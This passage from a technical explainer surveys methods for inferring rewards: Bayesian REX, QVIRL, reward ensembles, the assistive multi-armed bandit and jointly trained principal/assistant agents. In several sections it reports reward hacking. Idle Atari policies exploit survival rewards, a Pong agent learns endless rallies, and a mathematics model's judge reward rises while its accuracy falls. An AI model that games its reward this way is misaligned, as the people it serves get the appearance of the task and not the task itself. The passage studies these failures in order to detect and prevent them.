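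That state came from a policy that was already optimal for the skill, and no person had acted in the environment. The result is evidence that the inference can work in environments with too many states to list, but it does not test whether a robot can learn from a real room which things to leave alone. Both versions of RLSP also produce a single best estimate of the reward. Shah and colleagues had tried sampling from the full distribution in the original version, but found it noisy and slow. Deep RLSP thus brought reward inference into deep reinforcement learning without the uncertainty that makes IRD cautious. Keeping that uncertainty would require a way to sample from a distribution over neural reward functions.

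## Distributions over neural reward functions in Atari and driving

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually represents its belief about the reward as a large set of sampled reward functions, typically drawn with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The sampler starts with one candidate reward, proposes a small random change, and compares how well the old and new versions explain the demonstrations. It accepts every change that improves the fit and some that worsen it. Over many steps, the candidates it visits approximate the belief.

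Each comparison takes a lot of computation because, under Boltzmann rationality, the fit depends on the value Q of each available action, and so on how well an agent could do afterwards under the candidate reward. Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* that every sample therefore requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem. For an Atari game, that means more than 10 hours of PPO training, so 100,000 samples would take over a century on one machine. The method in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) cuts the time for 100,000 samples to about five minutes on a laptop.

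### Bayesian reward extrapolation

Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX) can check a candidate reward without any training because it uses a different kind of evidence, rankings of demonstrations. It adds up the candidate's reward along two recorded games and compares the totals with the games' ranking.

For each game, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from partly trained PPO agents and ranked them by game score, which gives 66 pairs. They masked the score and the number of lives in the images. A neural network learned to compress four consecutive frames into 64 numbers, the features φ(s). It trained on several tasks at once, including predicting which action came between two frames, how far apart in time two frames were, and which of two clips came from the higher-ranked demonstration. The researchers added the tasks other than ranking because a network trained only on the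 rankings could overfit to them and miss features that affect the score.

They then froze everything except the last layer, a vector w of 64 weights. The reward of a state is w · φ(s), so the total for demonstration i is w · Φᵢ, where Φᵢ is the sum of φ(s) over its states. The likelihood of the rankings is

P(rankings | w) = Π exp(β w · Φⱼ) / ( exp(β w · Φᵢ) + exp(β w · Φⱼ) ),

with the product over all pairs in which demonstration j ranks above demonstration i. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to a choice between two whole games. Multiplying by a prior P(w) gives the belief, up to a constant. The sums Φᵢ never change, so the network processes each demonstration only once. After that, testing a new w takes 12 dot products.

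The same trick reduces the computation needed to evaluate a policy π. The researchers ran the policy 100 times, averaged its feature sums to get Φ_π, and multiplied Φ_π by each sampled w to get one predicted return per sample. The mean of these returns is the policy's expected return. Their 0.05 quantile, the return that 95 percent of the samples exceed, measures how badly the policy might do under rewards that also fit the rankings.

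Rankings provide different information from expert actions and work best when the demonstrations vary in quality. On small grids with 20 ranked demonstrations of random behaviour, Bayesian REX earned 0.006 less reward than the best policy, while standard Bayesian IRL earned 3.078 less. But with 30 optimal demonstrations, Bayesian IRL earned 0.006 less than the best policy and Bayesian REX earned 0.034 less, even after the researchers added random behaviour and ranked it below the demonstrations.

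### Game scores

Brown and colleagues trained a game-playing agent with PPO on either the average of the sampled rewards or the most probable one. T-REX, in the last column, learns a single reward from the same rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
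| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both versions beat the best demonstration in every game, and Bayesian REX beat T-REX in three of the five. The choice between the two made a large difference in Enduro, a racing game where players score by passing other cars.

However, these agents were not cautious, because neither the average nor the most probable reward reflects how much the samples differ. Brown and colleagues used the quantile only to check finished policies and left using it during training to future work.

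### Testing policies that do nothing

Better demonstrations often last longer, so a learned reward may give a small positive amount for every step survived. A policy can exploit this by staying alive without playing. To test whether the quantile would reveal such a policy, the researchers evaluated one that never acts and scores zero in all five games. The table compares it with the most trained of four ordinary PPO policies.

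| Game | Idle: mean | Idle: 0.05 quantile | Trained: mean | Trained: 0.05 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | −31.7 | 526.2 | 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 3.8 | 150.5 | 63.8 |

Beam Rider is the clearest success. The idle policy has the higher mean but a far lower quantile. Its mean is about 0.001 per step and its quantile about −0.016. Because the policy survives for nearly 100,000 steps, a small uncertainty about the value of each idle step adds up to a large uncertainty about the whole game.

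The other games give weaker support. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean alone ranks the idle policy last. In Seaquest, the quantile is as wrong as the mean. In Breakout, the quantile places the idle policy, which never releases the ball, below the trained one but far above the agent that Bayesian REX produced. That agent scored 401 points but had a quantile of −370.2. Brown and colleagues suggest that it looked risky because it hit upper layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached.

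Adding ranked demonstrations corrected both mistakes. In Seaquest, one demonstration of idling lowered the idle policy's quantile from 842.5 to −578.2. In Breakout, the researchers added one game from the good agent, ranked above the original demonstrations, and one from the idle policy, ranked below them. The good agent's quantile rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. So the quantile seems more useful for finding policies a person should inspect than for deciding which one to deploy.

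The method also correctly ranked four styles of human driving in Enduro. One of the researchers either drove well, alternated between passing and being passed, stayed beside the last car, or rammed other cars. The quantiles fell in that order, from −113.2 for good driving to −214.3 for ramming.

A policy trained to maximize the learned reward is a harder case, because training favours behaviour that the reward overvalues. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, an agent trained on the real score got 2,135 and the Bayesian REX agent got 649, but the Bayesian REX agent's predicted mean and quantile were both nearly twice as high as the other agent's.

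### Inferring values before rewards

Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), a method from August 2026, goes back to learning from unranked demonstrations. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this affordable by reversing the order of the inference. Finding optimal values from a reward requires reinforcement learning, but finding the reward from optimal values takes one subtraction:

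R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ · E[ max Q\*(s′, a′) ].

Here Q\* is the return from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. The maximum is over next actions a′ and the expectation is over next states s′. The equation is the Bellman update rearranged to give the reward.

QVIRL therefore approximates the belief over optimal values. For any state and action, a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for Q\*, and a vector that determines how strongly this value correlates with others. The values are jointly Gaussian. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian. The subtraction then gives a distribution over rewards directly.

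The correlations matter a great deal in this step. Suppose that an action's value and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 2, and γ = 0.8. If the two values are independent, the reward has a standard deviation of about 2.6. If their correlation is 0.9, the reward's standard deviation falls to about 0.9, because most of the uncertainty cancels in the subtraction.

Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions likely under Boltzmann rationality and penalizes moving the implied rewards away from their prior. This is *variational inference*, which fits a distribution of a chosen shape by gradient descent instead of drawing samples. For games, training also updates the layers that process the images, whereas Bayesian REX freezes its features before estimating uncertainty.

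### Going around an unknown tile

A small grid shows how an agent can use this belief. The agent knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on the shortest route to the goal from the bottom right corner. Its prior for that tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It observes one demonstration, which is consistent with either crossing the tile or avoiding it.

Planning with the mean of the resulting belief gives a value of 8.0 for crossing and 5.2 for going around, so the agent crosses. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent goes around. The value of crossing falls roughly in proportion to the number of standard deviations subtracted, so subtracting a little more than one would change the route.

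Changing the units of reward can change the agent's choice under the variance penalty that Liampas used, but not under this rule, because a standard deviation has the same units as the reward. Like worst-case planning in inverse reward design, however, this rule would keep the agent away from an unknown tile that turned out to be good.

### How well QVIRL measures uncertainty

Bajgar and colleagues checked the approximation on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five short demonstrations each. They compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, a slower MCMC method that samples from the true posterior, and with AVRIL, an earlier variational method. QVIRL's 90 percent intervals contained the true reward 90.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for ValueWalk and 52.1 percent for AVRIL.

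They also trained cautious policies using *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst cases, which here were the worst 10 percent of sampled rewards. CVaR reflects rare disasters that a quantile can miss. If a policy returns −100 with probability 0.04 and +4 otherwise, its 0.05 quantile is +4, but its CVaR over the worst 5 percent is −79.2.

With QVIRL, optimizing cautiously, for CVaR, lowered the average return from 106.4 to 89.6 and raised the worst-case return only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error. These returns were evaluated under ValueWalk's belief, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal. Averages can exceed 100 because the scale uses the true reward. When the agent used ValueWalk's own belief, caution raised the worst-case return from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the average from 112.1 to 107.7. Bajgar and colleagues conclude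 that QVIRL approximates the extremes of the belief, which a cautious agent depends on, less accurately than its mean.

In larger environments, QVIRL was tested mainly on performance, and it did well. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and Highway, where a car changes speed and lanes in traffic, it reached expert-like returns with fewer demonstrations than the other methods. The other methods caught up by 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in Highway. In Atari, QVIRL learned from 20 demonstrations and scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong method without a distribution over rewards. QVIRL also gave much higher probability to expert actions it had not seen in training. Training on one GPU took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders.

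In Lunar Lander, QVIRL used its belief about the reward to select the starting states for the expert's next demonstrations, which substantially outperformed choosing them at random. The experts in the three larger settings were trained networks whose actions followed the Boltzmann model, and QVIRL used the same β that had generated the demonstrations. In separate grid tests with the wrong β, slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was generally safer than overestimating it.

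A low quantile or CVaR can also describe randomness in the reward itself, rather than uncertainty about a fixed reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) infers rewards that vary randomly even when the state and action are the same, as they might when a robot handles a fragile object. Its policies maximize the average of the worst 5 percent of returns. More demonstrations or questions to the person can narrow a belief about a fixed reward, but they cannot remove this variation.

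### Ensembles of reward networks

A cruder substitute for a posterior is an *ensemble*, a handful of reward networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The networks may also train on different samples of the data. Where the evidence is weak, their predicted rewards may differ, and the spread serves as an estimate of uncertainty. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that different random starting weights were enough to produce a diverse set of rewards.

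*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used an ensemble of three reward networks. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips, and the networks learned to predict their choices. The system generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. With 700 human comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. But choosing pairs by disagreement only roughly approximates choosing the most informative ones, and it made performance worse in some tasks.

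The disagreement did not affect how cautiously the agent behaved, because the policy was trained on the average of the three rewards. Other work has used disagreement to make the policy more cautious. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for language models, lists worst-case optimization and uncertainty penalties alongside simple averaging, and notes that ensembles often add overhead to training or running a system.

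New feedback during training protected Christiano and colleagues' agents from exploiting the learned reward. When people gave comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

Brown and colleagues compared their posterior with an ensemble of five T-REX networks. The ensemble's 0.05 quantile was lower for the idle policy than for all four ordinary policies in every game, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed. But the quantile was also too low for some good policies. In Beam Rider, it was lower for the best of the four policies than for the worst, and in Space Invaders it was higher for the idle policy than for two agents that scored 928 and 1,144. With only five networks, a low quantile mostly reflects the network that predicts the lowest return.

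### Errors that every network shares

More recent work on using ensembles to prevent reward hacking mostly concerns language models, where a reward model scores written answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined several real reward hacks and found that ensembles did not prevent them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using several other models to judge its solutions. Accuracy improved at first but later fell while the reward from the judges kept rising.

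Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding networks may not help. If J networks each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the error of their average has variance

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ).

With ρ = 0.5, five networks reduce the variance to 0.6σ² and a hundred reduce it only to about 0.505σ². The networks share the remaining error, so an agent can still exploit it when more networks are added.

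Disagreement cannot reveal this shared error either. If every network overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions. They also cite earlier research on language reward models in which choosing queries by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

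Ensembles work when their errors are independent enough. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that if the errors are unbiased, training on an ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward as the ensemble grows. Reward hacking persists if the networks share errors.

The Seaquest failure suggests that a Bayesian posterior has the same weakness. All its samples used the same frozen features and 12 demonstrations, and at least 95 percent of the samples overrated doing nothing. Drawing more samples would not have corrected this, but adding one new ranked demonstration did.

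### Learning from data without a partner

In all of these methods, the person supplies data but does not act in the environment alongside the agent, even when new comparisons arrive during training. The agent therefore cannot learn from how someone responds to its last action. Christiano and colleagues describe their system as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences.

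Bayesian REX and QVIRL are also two-stage learners. They can produce a detailed distribution over reward functions, but the policies they train maximize a fixed summary of it, such as its mean or its worst cases. Events during an episode don't change that summary.

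## The assistive bandit: a recurrent network helps a person who is still learning

All the methods described so far assume that the person already knows what she wants, but often she doesn't. Someone rearranging a desk may have to try several layouts before she finds one she likes, and a robot that treats her first attempt as a settled preference will help her keep a bad layout. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies perhaps the simplest assistance game with a person who is still learning what she wants. She and the robot act together in every round, so the robot's actions affect what she learns and therefore what she does next.

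### Requests and payoffs

A *multi-armed bandit* is a game with several slot machines, called arms. Each arm k pays out at random with a fixed average μₖ that the player doesn't know. Regret here compares the player with someone who pulls the best arm every time:

R(T) = Σₜ (μ\* − μ(aₜ)),

where μ\* is the average payoff of the best arm, aₜ is the arm pulled in round t, and the sum covers T rounds. If the best arm pays 0.8 on average, ten pulls of an arm that pays 0.5 add 3 to the regret. The player has to try the arms to find the best one, but every pull of a poor arm costs something.

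In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The human requests an arm, based on the pulls and payoffs she has seen.
2. The robot sees her request and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot does not see the payoff.

The reward parameters θ are the arms' payoff probabilities, which neither player knows at the start. The human learns about them from payoffs, and the robot only from her requests.

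### Mistaking a guess for a preference

Helping someone who knows θ is easy, even if she makes random mistakes. As long as she requests the best arm more often than any other, a robot that always pulls the arm she has requested most often will make only a finite number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. No strategy for an ordinary bandit can do this for every θ, because the regret from learning which arm is best grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

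The same robot can fail a learner permanently. Suppose she knows that one arm pays 0.5 on average, and a second, untried arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. She tries the second arm once and gets nothing, which happens with probability 0.2. If she always requests the arm with the higher average so far, she will request the first arm from then on. A robot that follows her most frequent request, and settles ties by her latest one, will keep pulling the first arm and lose 0.3 per round on average. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and this robot can get stuck in this way. One unlucky payoff can change all her later requests, so her mistakes are not independent noise.

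The robot can prevent this by exploring on her behalf. It keeps pulling every arm, though less and less often, and in the other rounds it pulls the arm she has requested most. Her averages then approach the true values. As long as she requests the arm with the highest average more often than any other, the pair's regret per round approaches zero.

Treating a learner as noisily optimal also makes the robot overconfident within a few rounds. In the paper's experiments, a noisily optimal human knows θ, requests the best of four arms with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks an arm at random, so she requests the best arm 92.5 percent of the time and each of the others 2.5 percent. After two identical requests, a robot that assumes this model is 99.8 percent certain that it knows the best arm. But a learner's first request is a guess, and she may repeat it only because the first pull paid. If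 the payoff probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an arm that has paid on its only pull has a 40 percent chance of being the best of the four.

Chan and colleagues measured this error by inferring θ from five requests and scoring the resulting belief by the log-density it gave to the true θ. The prior scores 0. For a learner who usually requested the arm with the best average so far, the correct model scored 0.49 and the noisily optimal model scored −0.23, so a robot using the noisily optimal model would have estimated θ better by ignoring her requests. That model scored below zero for three of the five kinds of learner studied.

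Other human biases can cause the same problem. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who were, for example, short-sighted, overly optimistic or convinced that they controlled random events. Modelling them as noisily rational could again be worse than keeping the prior. Modelling the right type of bias did better, even with inexact parameters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved that a small error in the human model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if the bias is adversarial. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

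### A belief about a belief

Modelling her learning correctly makes the robot's problem much harder to solve. When the human knows θ, a belief over θ is enough to interpret her actions. Here her request depends on what she has seen, so the robot has to track θ together with her memory m. After the robot pulls arm a and receives her next request h, its belief becomes

b′(θ, m′) ∝ πᴴ(h | m′) · Σ b(θ, m) · P(r | θ, a),

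where the sum covers every earlier memory m and hidden payoff r that would have led to the new memory m′.

If each payoff is 0 or 1, her memory can be a count of how often each arm has paid. The robot knows how many times it has pulled each arm but not how many of those pulls paid. After ten pulls split 3, 3, 2 and 2, there are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 possible sets of counts. After 50 pulls split as evenly as possible, there are 33,124. Each set gives her a different belief about θ, so the robot needs a belief about her belief. To plan, it must also consider how each pull might change both beliefs over the rest of the game.

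This is still a POMDP, with θ and the human's memory as the hidden state. Standard planners can solve small versions, but many do a lot of computation before every action. Chan and colleagues wanted to test their robots over 100,000 games, so they trained a recurrent network instead.

### Training the memory to do the tracking

The training takes place entirely in simulation:

1. Draw a payoff probability for each arm from the prior.
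2. Run a program that plays the human and requests an arm.
3. Give the network the robot's previous pull and the new request. The network updates its memory and outputs a probability for each arm, and the robot pulls an arm drawn from these probabilities.
4. Draw the payoff, show it to the human program, and save it for training.
5. After a batch of complete games, update the network with PPO. Then start again with new payoff probabilities.

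PPO uses the payoffs to train the network, but the network never receives them as input. After training, it can therefore help someone whose payoffs nobody records. It has to infer from her requests which arms have produced payoffs.

The memory was a *gated recurrent unit*, a common type of recurrent cell that learns how much of its old content to keep at each step. Each batch contained 5,000 games of 50 rounds, and training ran for 100 batches, or 25 million rounds.

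The training objective doesn't specify what the memory should store, but remembering the useful parts of earlier requests leads to better pulls and more reward. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a recurrent network can in principle encode an agent's belief in its memory, because the agent's full history contains everything needed to compute that belief.

There is good evidence that this happens in ordinary bandits, where the network sees its own rewards. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on two-armed bandits and prediction tasks with known optimal solutions. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents but stored more information than they needed, probably because training didn't penalize them for keeping irrelevant details. For example, an optimal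 agent needs only the number of heads and tails to predict a biased coin, but a network may also store their order.

A recurrent network can fail when it has to look for information before using it. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an "oracle bandit". One of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives at most 1, but its reward identifies the best arm, so 0.3 means arm 3. An ordinary recurrent agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first but didn't use the information consistently. A version learned the optimal strategy when its memory was trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards. Good results on simple bandits therefore don't guarantee that a network will track beliefs well in a task that requires more deliberate exploration.

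### How much the robot helped

The experiments used four arms that paid 0 or 1, with payoff probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Chan and colleagues trained a separate robot for each of five simulated learners:

- *ε-greedy* requests the arm with the best average so far 90 percent of the time and a random arm otherwise.
- *Win-stay-lose-shift* requests the last arm pulled if it paid and a random other arm if it didn't.
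- *Thompson sampling* requests each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the payoffs so far.
- *Upper credible limit* (UCL) favours arms with high or uncertain payoffs and adds some noise. Researchers have used it to model how people play bandits.
- The *Gittins index* policy is optimal for an endless bandit in which later rewards count for less.

They also trained a robot for the noisily optimal human, who knows θ from the start.

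With the correct human model, the robots helped all the learners except the Gittins player. Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most, with assistance adding 3.75 to its reward. Its regret with assistance was 3.5, so its regret alone must have been about 7.3. The best unassisted player had a regret of 3.2, close to that of assisted win-stay-lose-shift. The Gittins player lost 0.71 with assistance. A perfectly trained robot would not have caused this loss, because it could have pulled whatever the player requested.

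The researchers then paired each robot with every kind of human. The table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with the human playing alone.

| Actual human | Correct model | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Robot assumes Gittins | Robot assumes noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
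| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| UCL | +2.43 | +1.76 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | +1.46 | +0.24 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

Robots trained on the assumption that the human was noisily optimal hurt every learner except UCL. The ε-greedy learner lost almost twice as much from such a robot as she gained from one with the correct model. Every wrong model in the study made her worse off, including models of other kinds of learning. For example, she lost 2.18 with a robot trained for Thompson sampling.

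The robot trained for the ε-greedy learner was the most adaptable. It helped all four learners who had room to improve, as well as the noisily optimal human. Training a robot for the exact learner it would assist was not always best. UCL gained slightly more from the robot trained for Thompson sampling (+2.51) than from its own. Nobody could predict in advance which pairings would work well, so the table doesn't provide a safe default for a person whose way of learning is unknown.

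### Why a worse player can be easier to help

Win-stay-lose-shift works poorly for a human playing alone because she leaves even the best arm after every failure, so her regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. But when she plays with the robot, her requests reveal every payoff. If the robot pulls arm 3 and she then requests arm 3, that pull gave a reward. If she requests arm 1 instead, the pull gave no reward, and she chose arm 1 at random.

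The robot therefore has as much information about the payoffs as she does. It can treat her requests as reports of the payoffs rather than as advice, and follow the best strategy for an ordinary bandit. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot paired with this player can match the optimal regret. A robot could also do this with someone who always requested one arm after a success and another after a failure, even though that strategy would be hopeless without a robot.

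Thompson sampling learns much better alone than win-stay-lose-shift does, but its requests are harder to interpret because they are partly random. After five requests, the log-density of the true θ was 0.02 for Thompson sampling, even with the correct model, compared with 0.95 for win-stay-lose-shift.

The paper also gives a lower limit on how much the human must communicate. If the robot is to pull the wrong arm with probability at most f, her requests must carry at least

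(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which of the N arms is best. With four arms and an error rate of 10 percent, this is 0.8 bits. Across 12 variants of the simulated learners, those whose first five requests carried more information had lower regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82). Less random versions of the same strategy were generally easier to help.

Related research examines what an observer can learn from a bandit player without helping her. An expert who always pulls the best arm reveals nothing about how bad the others are. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) showed that an observer can infer this from how long a learner takes to give up on each arm. A good learner soon stops trying bad arms, though, and then provides little further evidence about them. The observer in that paper also has to know the learner's algorithm.

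Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, relaxed this requirement by inferring the learner's current beliefs about the arms' payoffs rather than the true payoffs. Their method needs an estimate of how likely she is to choose each arm, and becomes unreliable once she almost always chooses the same one. A robot using it would learn most while she was still undecided, when her beliefs might still be wrong.

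### Exploring, observing and exploiting

In a second version of the game, the robot moves first. In each round, it either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull one. It sees her choice only if it lets her act, so it has to give up control to get information.

The network learned a strategy with three phases. At first the robot pulled the arms about equally often, although it couldn't see the rewards. This gave the human a good estimate of each arm's reward. The robot then let her choose for several rounds and observed which arm she preferred. For the remaining rounds it pulled that arm itself, which avoided her occasional random choices.

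The network learned these phases because they increased the total reward; Chan and colleagues did not program them. A robot trained for the noisily optimal human skipped the exploring phase, since she had nothing to learn. This difference explains much of the loss from using the wrong model, because a robot trained for a human who already knows what she wants does not learn to help her find out.

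The win-stay-lose-shift player's choices were easy to interpret, but this helped less in this version because the robot could learn about a payoff only by letting her act, and she revealed each failure by pulling a random arm. In another version, the two players took turns, and her choices also took effect. In both versions, the robots still helped players who used win-stay-lose-shift, ε-greedy or UCL, and assuming a noisily optimal human was again worse than no assistance in almost every case.

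### Chan's reassessment and the missing human data

Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, reviewed it in 2026. Chan still considers its central idea sound, because people often discover their preferences only through experience and a system that infers preferences must account for this. Chan thinks the most important result is the proof that a robot can go wrong indefinitely if it ignores the human's learning. Using deep reinforcement learning to solve the POMDP is arguably a second contribution. Chan now finds it fairly obvious that a person who communicates well can be easier to help than one who plays well, a result the paper called surprising.

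Chan's main criticism is that the game may be too simple to be interesting. The project began as a more general framework for people who learn their own rewards, but the researchers narrowed it to bandits after a conference rejected the first version. This removed all environments that change in response to the players' actions. Chan also regrets leaving out the comparisons with a conventional POMDP solver, which had confirmed that the trained robots' networks were optimal in some environments.

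A more practical problem is that the paper doesn't explain how to build a model of human learning into an algorithm. The researchers wrote a program to simulate each learner and used black-box optimization to find a response. PPO can find a good response to any learner that a program can simulate, but someone has to write that program. Chan thinks a simple test with data from real people, even in a toy setting, would have been more valuable than most of the additional theorems and experiments.

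Data on real bandit players suggest that a robot would find them harder to interpret than the easiest simulated learner. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026) had 258 people choose repeatedly between two options whose rewards changed over time. On average, they repeated a choice 93.3 percent of the time after a reward and switched 39.2 percent of the time after no reward. None strictly followed win-stay-lose-shift. If rewards and failures were equally likely, a robot that saw such a person repeat a choice could be only 61 percent sure that the choice had been rewarded the time before. Each choice would provide about 0.12 bits of information about the previous outcome, compared with 1 bit from a strict win-stay-lose-shift player. A robot that also tracked the person's earlier choices could do somewhat better, but it would need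 a good model of how the person learns.

Real people also respond to help in ways that the simulated learners could not. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play a six-armed bandit for 30 rounds with several algorithms that observed the payoffs but could only suggest an arm. People playing alone had an average regret of 23. The two best algorithms had regrets of 22 and 23 alone, but people paired with the first did 6 points better than people paired with the second. People paired with a much weaker algorithm, which had a regret of 36 alone, did about as well as those paired with the algorithm that had 23.

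The participants changed their choice immediately after seeing a suggestion only about once per game, but the suggestions influenced what they chose in later rounds. They also explored in such different ways that one fixed human model would have misrepresented many of them. Twenty-one tried most of the arms early and then settled on one or two, while the other 31 kept exploring throughout. Most people in the first group got their best score with the algorithm that explored early and became greedier toward the end, but only 16 percent of the second group did.

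Later work has begun to fit the model of learning to people's behaviour. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) fitted a model to data from 12 people who were learning to steer a robot remotely, then tested a robot that used that model to teach ten others. The robot modified their commands and at first exaggerated how it moved so that they would notice. These participants already knew what they wanted the robot to do and were learning how it moved.

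## Fruit gathering: training an assistant together with a simulated person

The bandit robots needed a hand-written program for every kind of person. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, by Mark Woodward, Chelsea Finn and Karol Hausman of Google Brain, avoids this by training the simulated person too. Two neural networks start out unable to play and learn together from a shared reward. The *principal* stands in for the human and observes the goal, which the assistant has to infer. After training, a real person takes the principal's place.

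Unlike a fixed human model, a principal that learns can also learn to teach the assistant. But joint training only optimises the two policies to work well together, with no incentive for the principal to behave like a person.

### The game

In the basic game, a 5-by-5 grid holds ten objects of two classes, such as lemons and plums, and one class is the target. At each step, each agent moves one cell or stays in place. When either agent enters a cell with an object, the object disappears and both agents receive +1 if it belongs to the target class and −1 if it doesn't. An episode lasts ten steps.

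The reward parameters θ therefore have only two possible values. During an episode the assistant observes neither the rewards nor the principal's chosen actions, so it has to work out the goal from where the principal goes and what the principal picks up. For each experiment, Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents and tested each pair on 100 tasks. The tasks were new to the agents in all but one experiment.

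### Two ways to train a pair

The simpler training method gives each agent its own recurrent Q-network. For agent i, the network estimates the return Qᵢ(o, a, h) from taking action a, given its current observation o and its memory h. Training reduces the squared error

[ r + γ · max Qᵢ(o′, a′, h′) − Qᵢ(o, a, h) ]²,

where r is the joint reward, the primes mark the next step, and the maximum is over next actions a′.

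This target is unreliable when two agents learn at once. Suppose the assistant stands still while the principal picks up a lemon. The assistant's network receives +1 for standing still, but may later receive 0 for the same action in a similar position. It has to predict rewards that depend on actions it can't observe. The principal's policy also keeps changing, so a step to the left that meant "lemons" early in training may mean something else later.

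The second method addresses the problem of unobserved actions. It estimates one value for the pair and splits it into a shared part and a part for each agent:

Q = V(both agents' observations and memories) + Aᴾ(oᴾ, aᴾ, hᴾ) + Aᴬ(oᴬ, aᴬ, hᴬ).

V is the value of the situation. The *advantages* Aᴾ and Aᴬ measure how much the principal's and the assistant's actions add to or subtract from V. Each agent chooses the action that maximizes its own advantage, so the agents need V only in training, and the assistant can act without the principal's private information.

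The sum assumes that the two actions affect future reward independently, which is not always true. If both agents stand next to the same lemon, either can earn 1 by stepping onto it, but they can't earn 2 by both doing so. The researchers accepted the sum as a useful approximation.

Independent networks were stable enough when the agents observed the grid as lists of symbols. With images, the joint reward collapsed below 0.1 in 75 percent of training runs. The shared value function reduced this only to 64 percent, but its failures came sooner, after 5.6 hours on average instead of 9.7. For every successful run, one would expect to spend about 10 hours on failed runs with the shared value function and about 29 hours with independent networks. The image results below must come from runs that did not collapse, so they do not represent typical joint training.

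### Learning from a single step

In the first experiment, both agents could see the whole grid. The researchers ran it once with no movement penalty and once with a penalty of 0.4 each time the principal moved. They compared the trained pair with a principal trained to act alone, an assistant that could see the target class, and an assistant without memory.

| | Free movement: joint reward | Free movement: earned by assistant | Principal pays to move: joint reward | Principal pays to move: earned by assistant |
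|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sees the goal | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Assistant infers the goal | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Assistant without memory | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
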